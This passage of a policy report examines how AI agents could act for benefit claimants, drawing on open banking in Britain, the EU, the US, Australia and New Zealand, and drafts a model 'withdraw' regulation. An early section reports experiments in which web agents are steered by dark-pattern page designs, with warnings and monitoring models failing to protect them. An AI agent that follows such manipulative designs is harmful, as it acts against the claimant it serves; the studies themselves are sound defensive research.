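The same experiments offer some support for short lists. When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers got 4.3% less value from their purchases with GPT-4o, 44% less with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% less with Claude Sonnet 4. But a benefit claim needs perhaps ten actions, so these results don't justify leaving any of them out.

### Web pages designed to steer

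An agent that cannot withdraw a claim through the API may try the office's website, where both the layout and the wording can steer it. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tests agents on 700 web tasks built around "dark patterns", which are designs intended to deceive or manipulate users. Of these tasks, 600 were generated and 100 came from real websites. Each agent tried each task ten times. The table shows how often these designs worked on the generated tasks. Obstruction means putting barriers in the way of something the user wants, for example by making it easy to sign up and hard to cancel.

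| Who did the task | All designs | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 91.7% |
| o3 | 59.6% | 85.7% |
| People | 31.0% | 44.0% |

The agents completed the tasks at least 98% of the time on versions of the same pages without the manipulation. Neither warnings in the prompt nor separate monitoring models reliably protected them from it.

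The obstruction result matters most for "withdraw". In these tests, agents coped with tedious cancellation processes much worse than people did, even though software does not get tired or bored. If a benefit office put "submit" on its front page and "withdraw" behind four menus and a warning, agents of that generation might fail at withdrawing more often than the claimants themselves would.

*SusBench* (2025) reports less alarming figures. Its five agents avoided manipulative designs between 62.4% and 68.3% of the time, with the best result from an agent using GPT-5, while people avoided them 67.5% of the time. People fell for the designs about a third of the time in both experiments, but agents fell for them much more often in Cuvin and colleagues' experiment. Generated pages don't explain the difference, because Cuvin and colleagues' agents also fell for 55% to 71% of the designs from real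 websites. The software that connects the model to the browser may explain some of it.

*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) falls in between. Obstruction was again among the most effective designs, working 52.2% of the time. Two of the agents that completed the most tasks were also the most susceptible to dark patterns. *DECEPTICON* likewise reports that larger models and more reasoning make agents easier to manipulate, although GPT-5 did better than the older GPT-4o in its main comparison. None of these three experiments tested 2026 models.

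*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that human oversight helped agents avoid manipulative designs, but people supervising an agent tended to focus on the path it had chosen and noticed less of the manipulation around it. A claimant who sees her agent filling in an amendment may check the figures carefully without noticing that the option to withdraw is missing. The agent's request for approval should therefore start with the mismatch, such as "You asked me to withdraw, but I can only find a way to amend."

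### APIs compared with browsers

None of these experiments tested agents on the same task through both an API and a browser. The closest comparison is the shopping test in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, where agents with structured access did better.

Separate tests show that agents can work through either tools or a browser. GPT-5 completed 82% of tasks using tools in Zhao and colleagues' simulated airline service and 87% in the retail one. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns*, the best browser agent completed 76.3% of its tasks when the pages contained no manipulation. The tasks were different, so these figures are weak evidence of which route is better. Browser agents have improved. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* reports that the best GPT-4 agent in an early web benchmark completed 14.41% of tasks, compared with 78.24% for people.

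An API should still be more reliable for a withdrawal because it takes fewer steps, which gives the agent fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It succeeds 98% of the time with one API call, but only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰) on a website that takes ten clicks and entries. If each step costs the same amount of money, the website also costs ten times as much. These figures are invented, and a good agent corrects some of its mistakes.

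The ways an office can steer an agent also depend on whether the agent uses its website or its API. On the website, the agent encounters every design that steers people, such as hidden buttons and pre-ticked boxes. An API has neither, but the office can still slant the descriptions of the options and the order in which they appear.

If an AI agent finds no "withdraw" option in the API, it should tell the claimant before using the website instead, because she may prefer to telephone.

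## Open banking: a common list imposed on banks

Software that dealt with bank accounts once had the same problem as an AI agent that finds no "withdraw" option in an API. Banks offered outside firms no official connection, so budgeting apps asked customers for their online banking passwords, logged in as them and copied the figures off the page. To let an app read her balance, a customer also had to give it the means to move her money. The bank could not easily tell the app from the customer, and the app could stop working if the bank redesigned the page.

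Banks had little reason to build anything better for firms that wanted to compete with them. In 2016, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that the older, larger banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers. Its 2017 order required the nine largest banks and building societies to give outside firms access to customers' accounts through shared APIs. Open banking launched on 13 January 2018, according to TechRepublic's *UK Open Banking Celebrates 8th Anniversary With 16M Users* (2026).

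### One payment from consent to settlement

Suppose a woman uses a budgeting app to pay £150 of council tax. The app company is a payment initiation provider, a firm licensed to instruct a customer's bank to pay at the customer's request. Here it instructs her bank, the counterparty. Open Banking Limited, which maintains the British standard, divides such a payment into six steps in its *Payment Initiation API Profile*.

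| Step | What happens | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree | She tells the app to pay the council £150 | None yet |
| 2. Register | The provider sends the details to her bank, which returns a consent number | Consent awaiting authorisation |
| 3. Approve | The app sends her to her bank, which checks who she is and shows her the payment | Consent authorised |
| 4. Check funds (optional) | The provider asks whether the account holds enough money | No change |
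| 5. Order | The provider submits the payment under that consent number | Consent used, payment received |
| 6. Follow up | The provider asks the bank what has happened | For example pending, settled or rejected |

At step 2, the bank has only the provider's claim that the customer agreed. It checks with her at step 3, on its own website or in its own app, so the provider never needs her password. She can approve or reject the payment at that point, but cannot change the amount from £150 to £100.

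An ordinary API permission called "payments" allows a firm to start payments but does not specify how much it may send, to whom or when, so the consent record holds those details for one payment.

A benefit office could copy this design. The claimant's agent would register a request to withdraw a specific claim. Before acting on it, the office would show the claimant the request and warn her that she would lose her claim date, so that she could stop a mistaken request.

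The drawback is that she has to be available to approve each payment. Authorisation for a single payment should last a few minutes at most, according to Open Banking Limited's *Read-Write API Specifications*, so she cannot approve a payment today and leave the app to make it when the bill arrives.

### A payment the app can start but not cancel

The customer could instead ask the app to schedule the council tax for the first of next month or to set up a standing order, since the standard supports both. But if she loses her job a week later and wants to stop the payment, the app cannot do it for her. Open Banking Limited's *Scheduled Payments* (2021) notes that the standard does not support amending or cancelling future-dated payments through a provider, and its *Standing Orders* (2021) has the same note. She has to cancel through her bank, which she can do online if the bank's own service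 allows it.

The Payment Services Regulations 2017 generally let a payer revoke a future-dated payment until the end of the business day before it is due. Like the British benefit claimant, she has a legal right, but her software cannot use it.

Later versions have not closed the gap. *OBL publishes Open Banking Standard v4.0 to assure future ecosystem growth* describes version 4.0 as the first major release since 2018. This version includes a "cancelled" status for future-dated payments and standing orders, so the app can see when a customer has cancelled one at her bank. Open Banking Limited's answers to developers confirm that the app still cannot cancel it for her.

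Open Banking Limited published the current version, 4.0.1, on 18 March 2026 (*Guidance on Change Management*, 2026). Its announcement, *OBL publishes Open Banking Standard v4.0.1*, describes refinements to existing requirements rather than significant new functions. The highlighted changes include more data on international payments and a risk indicator for cryptoassets, but no cancel action.

The standard does require a provider's app to tell a customer, when she sets up a future-dated payment or standing order, that she can change or cancel it only through her bank. An AI agent should give a benefit claimant the same kind of warning before it lodges a claim that it cannot withdraw.

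Cancelling through a provider is technically possible, because another standard already supports it. The Berlin Group, an association of European banks and payment organisations, publishes API guidelines that banks in much of the European Union use. They include a payment cancellation request, in which the provider sends a "delete" command with the payment's number. The bank can then do one of three things:

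- cancel the payment immediately
- ask the customer to authorise the cancellation
- return an error because the payment can no longer be cancelled, for example after the cut-off time

A "withdraw" action for benefits would need much the same responses. But the Berlin Group lets each bank decide whether to support cancellation, so a provider may be unable to use the action at a customer's bank even though the standard includes it.

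### What the standard leaves to each bank

The British standard also leaves banks plenty of discretion. Each bank sets its own maximum payment, the standing order frequencies it accepts and how far ahead a customer can schedule a payment. It should publish these limits for developers, and it must reject any request it cannot handle. A provider that wants to offer the same service to everyone therefore has to design for the most restrictive bank's limits or make exceptions.

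Banks also choose which version of the standard to use. Open Banking Limited recommends that they adopt a major version within six months and a minor one within three, and give providers at least three months' notice of changes. Providers need the notice because even a minor version can stop their existing software from working until they update it, according to Open Banking Limited's *Change and Communication Management*.

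One rule limits this discretion well. If a bank offers a "conditional" function to customers online, it must also offer it through the API. A similar rule for benefits would require an office with a "withdraw" button on its website to give agents a "withdraw" action too. The rule would not have helped the care leavers who could not claim Universal Credit early, because the website did not let anyone claim early.

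The standard also lets banks limit API traffic, but they must publish their limits. Open Banking Limited tells them to consider whether a limit is reasonable and non-discriminatory, and whether the API remains at least as available as the bank's service for its own customers. Under similar conditions, a benefit office could not quietly cap agents at 500 claims a day while its website accepted any number.

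Providers still complain about inconsistency despite the common standard. Open Banking Expo's *Open Banking payments face reliability and data barriers, industry warns* (2026) reports that Chris Corbett of Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, blamed differences in payment limits, standards and reliability for holding back adoption. Plaid would benefit from more consistency among banks, but the complaint is plausible because the standard gives banks discretion.

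Reliability, at least, can be measured. According to Open Banking Limited, about 14 million API calls (0.48%) failed in September 2026, while 2.92 billion succeeded. Average availability was 99.51%, or about three and a half hours of downtime over the month.

These figures do not show how many payments failed. In June 2026, the nine banks handled 2.81 billion calls but only 40.16 million payments, or about 70 calls for each payment, so most calls were probably requests for account data. If benefit offices published similar figures, they would need to report each action separately, because a large number of successful status checks could hide a broken "withdraw" action in the average.

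### Who decided what in Britain

The CMA required the nine banks to open their accounts and left the technical details to a new body, which the banks funded. This was the Open Banking Implementation Entity, legally named Open Banking Limited. A trustee, whose appointment needed the CMA's approval, could settle disputes about what the banks had to build, so the banks could not veto the list.

That arrangement prevented deadlock but gave one person a great deal of power. In 2021, after complaints about the organisation, an independent investigation by Alison White found serious failures in its governance, and the trustee resigned. Open Banking Limited still needs its trustee's approval to publish a new version of the standard. Marion King is now both trustee and chair of the company.

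Another weakness of the order was that it covered a fixed programme of work. OBIE called version 3.1.10 of the standard the final release under the CMA's revised roadmap. The standard still needed maintenance and firms still wanted new functions, but somebody would need fresh authority to make banks build them. A one-off order to add "withdraw" to a benefits API would have the same problem when the law changed or claimants needed another action.

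In November 2024, the government made the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, the lead regulator for open banking. The FCA wants a successor to Open Banking Limited, for now called the Future Entity, to become the main body that sets standards for the APIs. According to the FCA's *FS25/4* (2025), the Future Entity would also monitor how well APIs perform, check that firms follow the standards and run a directory of participants. Payment Expert's *FCA future vision for UK open banking* (2025) pointed out that the plan left open questions about funding, consumer engagement and the body's scope.

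The FCA has no power to make firms create this body, so it asked them to agree on an organisation to lead the design. Most of the firms that replied in the winter of 2025–26 backed the same candidate. The FCA then had the consultancy KPMG organise a panel of industry participants to score two proposals, one from Open Banking Limited and one from the Smart Data Group. KPMG's *Open Banking Future Entity Industry Evaluation Recommendation Report* (2026) gives their scores as 63.88 and 46.00 out of 76.

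Open Banking Limited scored highest in all six categories, largely because it already runs the standard and the directory. Some panel members questioned its independence, and some thought it could do more to represent merchants and end users. Trade associations called the outcome "decisive, clear and unambiguous" in the Electronic Money Association's *Joint industry letter on the Future Entity UK Open Banking* (2026). But industry participants chose the criteria, scored the proposals and wrote the letter, so the result is weak evidence of what bank customers wanted.

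Customers had a small formal role in an earlier attempt to design the successor. The terms of reference in the Joint Regulatory Oversight Committee's *Design of the Future Entity Working Group* (2023) provided for at least seven representatives from industry, as well as two from businesses and two from consumer groups or with consumer expertise. The committee itself consisted of regulators and the Treasury. If benefit offices and software companies outnumbered claimants by as much in a group designing an action list, claimants could easily lose every argument about which actions to include.

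Open Banking Limited is now facilitating the design, while industry participants make the decisions. On 10 September 2026 the steering group appointed Ez Britton as independent chair. HM Treasury's July 2026 consultation, *Modernising payment services regulation*, repeated the government's commitment to lay the necessary legislation before Parliament by the end of 2026. The FCA plans to consult on long-term rules once it has the powers. King expects that the present company "won't exist as it does today because the order won't exist".

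Nearly nine years after the launch, then, Britain has a working standard but is still settling who will maintain it.

### How variable recurring payments joined the list

The variable recurring payment (VRP) is an example of how a new action gets onto the list. The customer approves a provider once, and the provider can then make payments of different amounts within set limits without asking her. She might allow up to £100 at a time and £300 a month for a year. This suits an AI agent better than single payments because she does not need to be present for each payment.

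Fintech firms wanted VRPs as an alternative to cards and direct debits. In July 2021 the CMA required the nine banks to support them for "sweeping", moving money between a customer's own accounts, such as from a current account to savings. The banks had to build this at their own expense and could not charge providers. The specification also lets a provider delete the permission when the customer withdraws it, a kind of cancellation that standing orders lack.

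Payments to businesses and government took much longer, because the CMA's requirement did not cover them and firms had to agree on a commercial model. Thirty-one firms set up a company, UK Payments Initiative, to run the scheme. The FCA and PSR's *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator* describes the funding as coming from 31 parties across the sector. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Open banking update* (2025), the first uses would include utility bills, financial services and payments to local and central government.

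The timetable slipped. In August 2025 the FCA described a scheme that would start the rollout that year. By December, the FCA said in *Commercial variable recurring payments* (2025) that it expected the first live payments in the first quarter of 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *UK Payments Initiative* (2026) reports that the company announced its launch on 2 June 2026, with a shared rulebook and a move to wider rollout after testing.

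Nearly five years passed between the July 2021 decision on sweeping and the commercial launch. Open Banking Limited's *An industry first* celebrates a shorter period, the 11 months between the FCA asking industry to create an operator and the announcement of the scheme. A claimant who needed a new action to deal with a change in benefit law could not wait five years.

The government now proposes to put more of this into law. According to Linklaters' *UK to future proof payment services*, banks would have to let regulated firms lodge a mandate for a series of payments. Banks could charge a fair fee in some circumstances, and the FCA could require commercial schemes to set prices centrally. The FCA hopes other schemes will compete with the first one, according to its *Open banking takes next step forward with launch of UK Payments Initiative*. Competition might lower prices, but rival rulebooks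 could bring back some of the differences a common standard was meant to remove.

Customers are using the new action. Sweeping VRPs made up 7.73 million of the 40.16 million open banking payments in June 2026, or 19%. Their number grew by 6.7% in a month, while single payments fell by 1.2%.

### The European Union: one legal right, several APIs

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, which took effect in January 2018, gives customers the right to use licensed providers to start payments from their online accounts. Banks cannot require these providers to sign a contract with them first. The directive does not specify an API, so market groups wrote several, including the Berlin Group's standard, STET in France and PolishAPI in Poland.

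The technical rules under the directive require a bank's API to perform as well as the website or app its own customers use, and the API must not create obstacles for providers. A 2020 opinion from the European Banking Authority explains what counts as an obstacle, such as making customers type in their account number on the bank's own pages before they can use a provider's service. Even a small extra step like this can drive away a large share of a provider's users.

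Unlike a list of actions, this ban on obstacles covers how hard an action is to use. A benefit office could offer every action on a list and still make a claimant prove her identity three times before she could use "withdraw". A ban on obstacles would give her grounds to object. But banks can defend almost any extra step as a security measure, so regulators have to decide case by case.

The Payment Services Regulation, which the European Commission proposed in 2023 as a replacement, is more specific. It lists prohibited obstacles and a minimum set of actions that banks would have to allow providers to take. These actions include placing and revoking a standing order, and starting and revoking a future-dated payment. Every EU bank would therefore need to support the cancellations that the British standard leaves out and the Berlin Group makes optional.

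The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, reached a political agreement on the regulation in November 2025. Banks will have a transition period before they must comply. The directive that the regulation replaces has shaped the market for most of a decade without guaranteeing that a provider could cancel what it had set up. Legislators may reasonably hesitate to name technical actions in a law, because names go out of date, but revoking a payment and withdrawing a benefit claim are old and stable legal acts.

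### The American dispute over who represents a consumer

In the United States, the argument has been about who may use the list. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires financial companies to give consumers their data on request. The act defines a consumer as an individual or an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for one, and it is not obvious whether that includes a budgeting app.

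In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule under which an app could act for a consumer if it told her what data it wanted, obtained her express consent and accepted limits on how it used the data. The permission would last at most a year unless she renewed it. The rule covered access to data, including the details needed to start a payment, but did not create a list of payment actions like the British one.

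A bank in Kentucky and two banking associations sued on the day the bureau issued the rule, arguing that the bureau had gone beyond the act. Under new leadership, the bureau began reconsidering the rule in August 2025. It asked whether "representative" should mean only someone with a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to put the consumer's interests first. It also asked whether banks should be able to charge for access. In October 2025 the court barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering it.

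A narrow reading of "representative", limited to those who accept a fiduciary duty, would have some merit, because a person who hands over her financial records should be able to expect loyalty from whoever receives them. But few apps accept that duty, so this reading could also protect banks from most of their new competitors. The same question would arise if a benefits law let "the claimant or her representative" withdraw a claim. A public body could publish every action the claimant needs and still turn away her AI agent by arguing that software, or the company that sells it, is not a representative.

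### What would carry over to public services

The consent record, the rule on conditional functions and the published performance figures would suit public services with little change.

Writing a common list would be harder for public services than for banks. The British standard's payment profile covers five kinds of payment, and a future-dated payment of £150 means much the same at Barclays as at Santander. The meaning of "withdraw" varies more from one benefit to another, as the rules for housing benefit and American retirement claims show. A common standard could define the request, the receipt and the errors, but each benefit would need its own deadline and legal effect.

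Open banking also limits who can call the API. In August 2026 Open Banking Limited counted 238 third-party providers, all regulated, so a bank knows which firm is making a request and a regulator can act if the firm misbehaves. A claimant's AI agent may come from a company that isn't regulated in this way.

Even in banking, the role of AI agents is not fully settled. The Treasury has acknowledged that existing payment rules "may not fully facilitate" them, according to Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026). Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at the firm, says the main difficulty is determining when an agent has exceeded the payer's authority, since liability depends on the answer. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity and delegated authority.

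Banks and public bodies differ most in their incentives. A bank that offers a poor API can lose customers to a rival, but a person cannot claim the same benefit from another office. Even so, competition between banks was weak, which is why the CMA intervened. It found that only about 3% of personal customers switched banks in a year. Banks built the APIs because an outside authority ordered them to, and an authority could also order a public body to build one.

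Enforcing that order would be harder. The FCA can fine a bank that breaks payment law, and the bank's shareholders bear the cost. A fine on a benefit office would come out of public money and might leave it with fewer staff to process claims. The regulator and the office would also both belong to the state, and ministers might control both budgets. A claimant could still go to court, as AM did over backdating, and a law that named the missing action would help her case.

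## Laws that name actions: Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom

In Australia and New Zealand, the government can name an action in law, and certain businesses must then accept it from a firm acting for the customer. Australia's law could cover almost any action by a bank or energy company, but no minister used it in its first 21 months. New Zealand's regulations name one kind of payment, and banks have had to accept it since December 2025.

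### How an action gets onto the Australian list

Australia's Consumer Data Right lets people send their bank and energy data to firms accredited by the competition regulator. In August 2024, the *Treasury Laws Amendment (Consumer Data Right) Act 2024* extended the scheme from sharing data to taking actions. The Australian Treasury's *Consumer Data Right* consultation had suggested covering payments, opening and closing accounts, switching providers and updating personal details.

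Suppose a woman moves house and wants an app to give her bank the new address. Several things have to happen before it can:

1. The responsible department arranges an analysis and a consultation, which includes any regulator of that type of action. The competition regulator and the Information Commissioner also analyse the proposal.
2. Under section 56ACA of the Competition and Consumer Act, the minister declares "updating an address" as a type of action and lists the classes of business that must accept it. Those businesses cannot opt out, and others can apply to join.
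3. Rules and technical standards set out what a valid request and a valid instruction contain.
4. The app company obtains accreditation for that type of action.
5. The woman makes a request, and the app company sends an instruction to her bank.
6. The bank carries out the instruction if it ordinarily performs actions of that type.

The app company must act "efficiently, honestly and fairly" and needs a valid request for each instruction. The bank cannot charge for processing an instruction unless the rules allow it, and cannot charge more than its usual price for the action itself. Either company can face a financial penalty for breaking these rules.

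The word "ordinarily" would matter to a benefit claimant. An office that accepts withdrawals by letter ordinarily performs withdrawals, so under a similar law it would probably have to accept them from her agent too. The British open banking rule is weaker because it covers only functions that the bank already offers online.

### The instruction and the action

The act regulates the instruction but leaves the action to existing law. The rules can specify how the app company tells the bank about the new address, but not how the bank must perform the update, which seems to rule out a time limit. The bank can still run its normal security checks, according to *Action Initiated?* (2024) by the law firm Ashurst.

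A company is not liable for giving or processing a valid instruction if it acts in good faith and complies with the scheme and any other law the regulations list. This protection does not cover how the bank performs the action.

Consumer Data Standards Australia's *Generic Action Initiation*, an experimental standard, lets an app handle an instruction in three steps, by validating it, staging it without submitting it, and then submitting it. Staging gives the customer a chance to confirm, as in British open banking. The draft also separates permission from instruction, so a claimant who allowed her agent to withdraw claims would not have withdrawn one by doing so.

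For a benefit claim, though, it is hard to separate the instruction from the action. In Britain, a notice withdrawing a claim takes effect on receipt, so the claim ends before the office updates its records. A rule about when an instruction counts as received would therefore also determine when the claimant's legal position changes.

### Why Australia has not declared an action

Days before the act passed, the Australian Treasury's *Albanese Government to reset Consumer Data Right* (2024) announced that the government would "not rush to declare new action types". Harrison's *Australia opens the next chapter of consumer data rights* (2026) reported on 22 May that the minister had still not designated any and that there were no regulations or technical standards for them.

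Little seems to have changed since then. The Australian Treasury's *Financial Innovation Strategy* (2026), published in September, sets out priorities for the scheme that all concern data, including making it easier for businesses to nominate someone to share their data and exempting some small banks. The latest news on the Consumer Data Right website includes an October consultation on draft authentication standards.

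Stephen Jones, then the assistant treasurer, gave the government's reasons in August 2024 in *Assistant Treasurer Stephen Jones' speech to CEDA*. He said the existing scheme cost too much and too few people used it. He also wanted to avoid duplicating the government's digital identity and payment reforms or weakening banks' protections against scams. Experiments would come first and inform the choice of actions.

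A review for the Treasury by Heidi Richards, summarised in Mallesons' *Rebooting the system* and based mainly on 26 interviews, supported the cost argument. The largest banks had each spent more than A$100 million on the scheme since 2020, and many companies, including smaller banks, had spent more than A$1 million. This spending was on data sharing, before anyone had built any actions.

The argument about low use has weakened. Retail Banker International's *Australia adds non-bank lenders to CDR framework* reports more than 1.3 million users, about 135% more than a year earlier, which implies an increase from roughly 550,000. But the payment reforms are unfinished. In its September strategy, the Treasury promised to introduce a bill on payment licensing and to consult on a new plan for the payments system before the end of 2026.

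### Richards's case against the two layers

Richards has since made a more fundamental objection. Richards (2026), in *CDR Action Initiation and the Complexity Curse*, argues that the design cannot work for most financial services, because existing laws regulate the instruction as well as the action. She gives several examples:

- **Licensing:** a firm that only passes on an instruction to open an account is probably "arranging" a financial product, which requires a licence.
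- **Product design:** a bank must define which customers a product suits, and the firms that distribute it must report complaints and unsuitable sales to the bank. A firm that sends instructions may count as a distributor.
- **Money laundering:** a bank can rely on another firm's identity checks only if the two have a written agreement and the bank reviews it regularly. The Consumer Data Right is supposed to work without such contracts.
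- **Bank supervision:** banks must oversee their important suppliers, including mortgage brokers. It is unclear how they could do so if they had to accept applications from brokers they had never dealt with.

The act does not settle whether a customer's fingerprint approval of a payment and the bank's fraud screening are part of the instruction or part of the action. The answer affects which rules apply and who is liable if a thief sent the request.

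Richards sees three possible solutions. Regulators could exempt these instructions from existing laws, but then people would ask why everyone else still needs the protections. The government could copy the protections into the scheme's rules, but it would have to update them whenever the original laws changed. Or banks could refuse instructions that conflict with their other duties, which would defeat much of the purpose of forcing them to take part.

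The government's own experiments support her. In workshops on switching energy plans, participants concluded that retailers would not rely on consents from the scheme unless they were protected from compliance risks. Participants in a mortgage experiment expected compliance to cost more than the technology. Many of them worked for companies that would bear those costs and so had reason to emphasise them. But Jones had said that experiments would guide the choice of actions, and these gave a minister little encouragement to choose any. Harrison names account switching as the most likely first action, although it is one of the cases where Richards finds the most conflicts.

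None of this proves that the two layers caused the delay. Jones did not mention the problem in 2024, and a government that gave actions a low priority would have behaved much the same. Nobody has drafted rules for a specific action, so Richards's argument rests on legal analysis and on experiments that were not run in a real service. She also accepts that the design might work in the simplest cases.

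Withdrawing a benefit claim is closer to those simple cases. The claimant is not buying a product, so there is no product licence to check or target market to define. The office already knows who she is from her claim, but it would still need to know whether the agent is acting for her. Ashurst describes a related worry among banks, which use a customer's device, internet address and timing to detect fraud. They lose that information when an intermediary sends the instruction. A benefit office could reduce the risk by asking the claimant to confirm the withdrawal.

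Brazil has avoided some of the conflicts between regulators. Its central bank regulates both open banking and consumer credit, so it could put the protections needed for moving a personal loan into the open banking rule itself. Only the original lender has to take part. A benefits department often drafts the regulations on claims as well, so it too could make the two sets of rules consistent. But unlike a central bank, it would be writing rules for dealings in which it is one of the parties.

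### New Zealand's single payment

New Zealand avoided most of these problems by choosing an action that banks and their customers already used. Regulation 8 of the New Zealand Government's *Customer and Product Data (Designations for Banking and Other Deposit Taking) Regulations* (2025) names the making of a payment from a customer's account to another account, under five conditions:

- The payment goes through the Bulk Electronic Clearing System, which Payments NZ operates.
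- It is in New Zealand dollars.
- It does not exceed the relevant limit.
- It does not need approval from two or more people.
- The customer's account already allows online payments outside the scheme.

Under the regulation, a bank can't on its own set a lower limit for payments through outside firms than for payments its customers make online. Suppose a bank lets customers pay up to $5,000 at a time online. If it publishes a limit of $2,000 for payments through outside firms, the limit for those payments is still $5,000, because the higher figure applies. The customer can tell the bank to set a lower limit for such firms, such as $500, and the bank and the firm can also agree on a lower limit.

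The final condition did much to make the regulation workable. Banks had to connect outside firms to a function they already ran, for customers who already had online access. They did not have to open accounts for strangers or assess anyone for a loan, so most of the conflicts Richards describes did not arise. But a bank does not have to offer an action through the scheme if its own website lacks it. Like the British open banking standard, the regulation omits cancelling a payment.

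The banks also had a head start. According to *Open banking regulations*, a page from New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), ministers wrote to the banks in 2017 and 2019 to encourage them to develop open banking themselves. The government later issued official standards for technical, security and operational requirements. It consulted on a draft in October 2025, and the regulations came into force on 1 December. Two months would have been far too short for banks to build to an unfamiliar design, so the timetable depended on the industry's earlier work.

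Other regulations cover details that the named action does not specify. Banks must give an accredited firm access within 20 working days of a complete request and cannot charge the firm for open banking. Firms must remind customers of active permissions every 12 months and explain how to revoke them. Accreditation to read data is separate from accreditation to make payments.

The rules started with four banks. For the first six months, the regulations named the particular app or website through which each bank offered online access. That clause then expired automatically. Kiwibank joined for payments in June 2026 and for account information in December.

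Permanent changes take longer. In March 2026 the government agreed to extend the scheme to accounts that customers reach through other channels, mainly those for businesses. It consulted on draft amendments in April, and banks would have to comply from June 2027.

### Whether these laws could cover a benefit office

Under the Australian act, a minister can declare that a state or territory body is a participant in the scheme, and can specify that it must accept actions as well as share data. The declaration of the action covers classes of "data holders", so the body would also have to hold data that the scheme covers.

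There is less precedent for federal bodies. The Treasury and the tax office are preparing a business case for letting taxpayers share their tax data through the scheme, so the government evidently sees a role for its own offices. But the proposal would only let an app read a tax record, not amend a return. The wording would also need attention, because the duty to perform an action applies to what a provider does "in the course of the person's business", and a benefit office could argue that deciding claims is not a business.

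New Zealand's regulations cover only banks and other deposit takers, so a benefit office would need a separate designation, if the parent act allows one. Regulation 8 is still a useful model because its form could also be used for actions other than payments.

In July 2024, the UK government announced that it would legislate to extend the open banking approach to other sectors. Those plans led to the smart data part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The government's *Smart Data Strategy* envisages schemes across the economy that benefit consumers and businesses. To help a benefit claimant, regulations for such a scheme would have to cover actions as well as data, and public bodies as well as companies. If they covered only data, her agent could check the progress of her claim but not withdraw it.

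### Regulation 8 rewritten for a benefit claim

The five conditions in regulation 8 can be translated almost word for word, but some of them then produce the wrong result.

| Condition for a payment | Direct translation | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the existing clearing system | Uses the office's existing API | Require an API, or an office without one escapes the duty |
| New Zealand dollars | A listed benefit | None |
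| Within the limit | Before the decision | Say what happens if a decision is imminent |
| One approver | Not a joint claim | Let couples withdraw if both confirm where the law requires it |
| Already possible online | Already possible online | Include withdrawals by letter or telephone |

The last change matters most for the claimant whose agent found only "submit". Her office accepts withdrawals by letter, so a direct translation would leave her exactly where she started. A revised version might read:

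> **Withdrawing a benefit claim**
>
> The office must accept a request from a claimant's authorised agent, through an API, to withdraw a claim for a benefit listed in the Schedule. This applies if the office has not decided the claim and the law lets the claimant withdraw it by any means, including a letter or telephone call. The office must show the claimant which claim would end and how this would affect her other payments, warn her that a new claim may have a later date, and ask her to confirm. If she confirms within 24 hours, the withdrawal takes effect from the time the office received the request. The office must not decide the claim while it waits, and further requests about the same claim do not extend the wait. For a joint claim, everyone whose agreement the law requires must confirm. The office must return a receipt showing when it received the request, or an error that gives the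 reason and names any action still open. It must not charge for the request or limit such requests more strictly than withdrawals made in other ways.

Suppose the agent sends the request at 10:02, an official is ready to refuse the claim at 10:05 and the claimant confirms at 10:20. Under paragraph 3, she has withdrawn in time. If she never confirms, the official can decide the claim the next morning. An agent could not keep postponing a refusal by sending a new request every day, because only the first request pauses the decision.

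The draft does not cover withdrawal after a decision, which the American retirement rules allow. That action would need its own name and regulation, because the claimant also has to repay.

It also requires more of a benefit office than regulation 8 required of New Zealand's banks, because many offices would have to build the API first. The Schedule could begin with one large benefit and set later dates for the others, much as Kiwibank had an extra six months to prepare for payments. The message format and error codes could go into a technical standard, so that changing them would not need a new regulation.

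## E-government interoperability frameworks: shared formats, local actions

Governments already have common rules and formats for connecting the systems of different public bodies, collected in interoperability frameworks. These let a benefit office, for example, check an address with the population register. If a framework also named the actions a service must offer, a claimant's AI agent could rely on finding a "withdraw" action at every benefit office. The main frameworks do not name such actions, although some have parts that could support a list of them.

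### The four layers of the European framework

The European Commission's *European interoperability framework* defines the framework as common principles, models and recommendations for public services that cross borders within the EU. The current version dates from 2017, and every member state has formally adopted it. The Commission's *Interoperability layers* divides interoperability into four layers.

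| Layer | What public bodies should do | How it could help with "withdraw" |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Screen laws for barriers to working together | Reveal a law that accepts withdrawals only on paper |
| Organisational | Document their processes and align them | Show at which stages a claimant can withdraw |
| Semantic | Agree on the format and meaning of data | Give "withdraw" one definition |
| Technical | Use open specifications to connect systems | Carry the request securely |

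None of the layers requires a service to offer a particular action. The organisational layer comes closest, because it asks public bodies to describe their processes with commonly accepted modelling techniques. A benefit office could do this with a state model like the one for housing benefit, but a clear diagram with no "withdrawn" state would also follow the recommendation.

Legal screening looks for problems such as rules that tie a service too strictly to one delivery method. It might flag a law that required a signed letter for every withdrawal. A law like Britain's regulation 31 would probably pass, because it lets the office decide whether to accept other channels and doesn't prevent it from building anything.

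The framework's semantic layer is meant to ensure that "what is sent is what is understood". A shared definition would help an agent that finds "withdraw" at one office and "cancel" at another. The framework encourages communities in each sector to write such definitions but does not provide them. It also advises that agreements between organisations leave each one "the maximum feasible internal and national autonomy", so the lack of shared action definitions is partly deliberate.

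### The Interoperable Europe Board and its assessments

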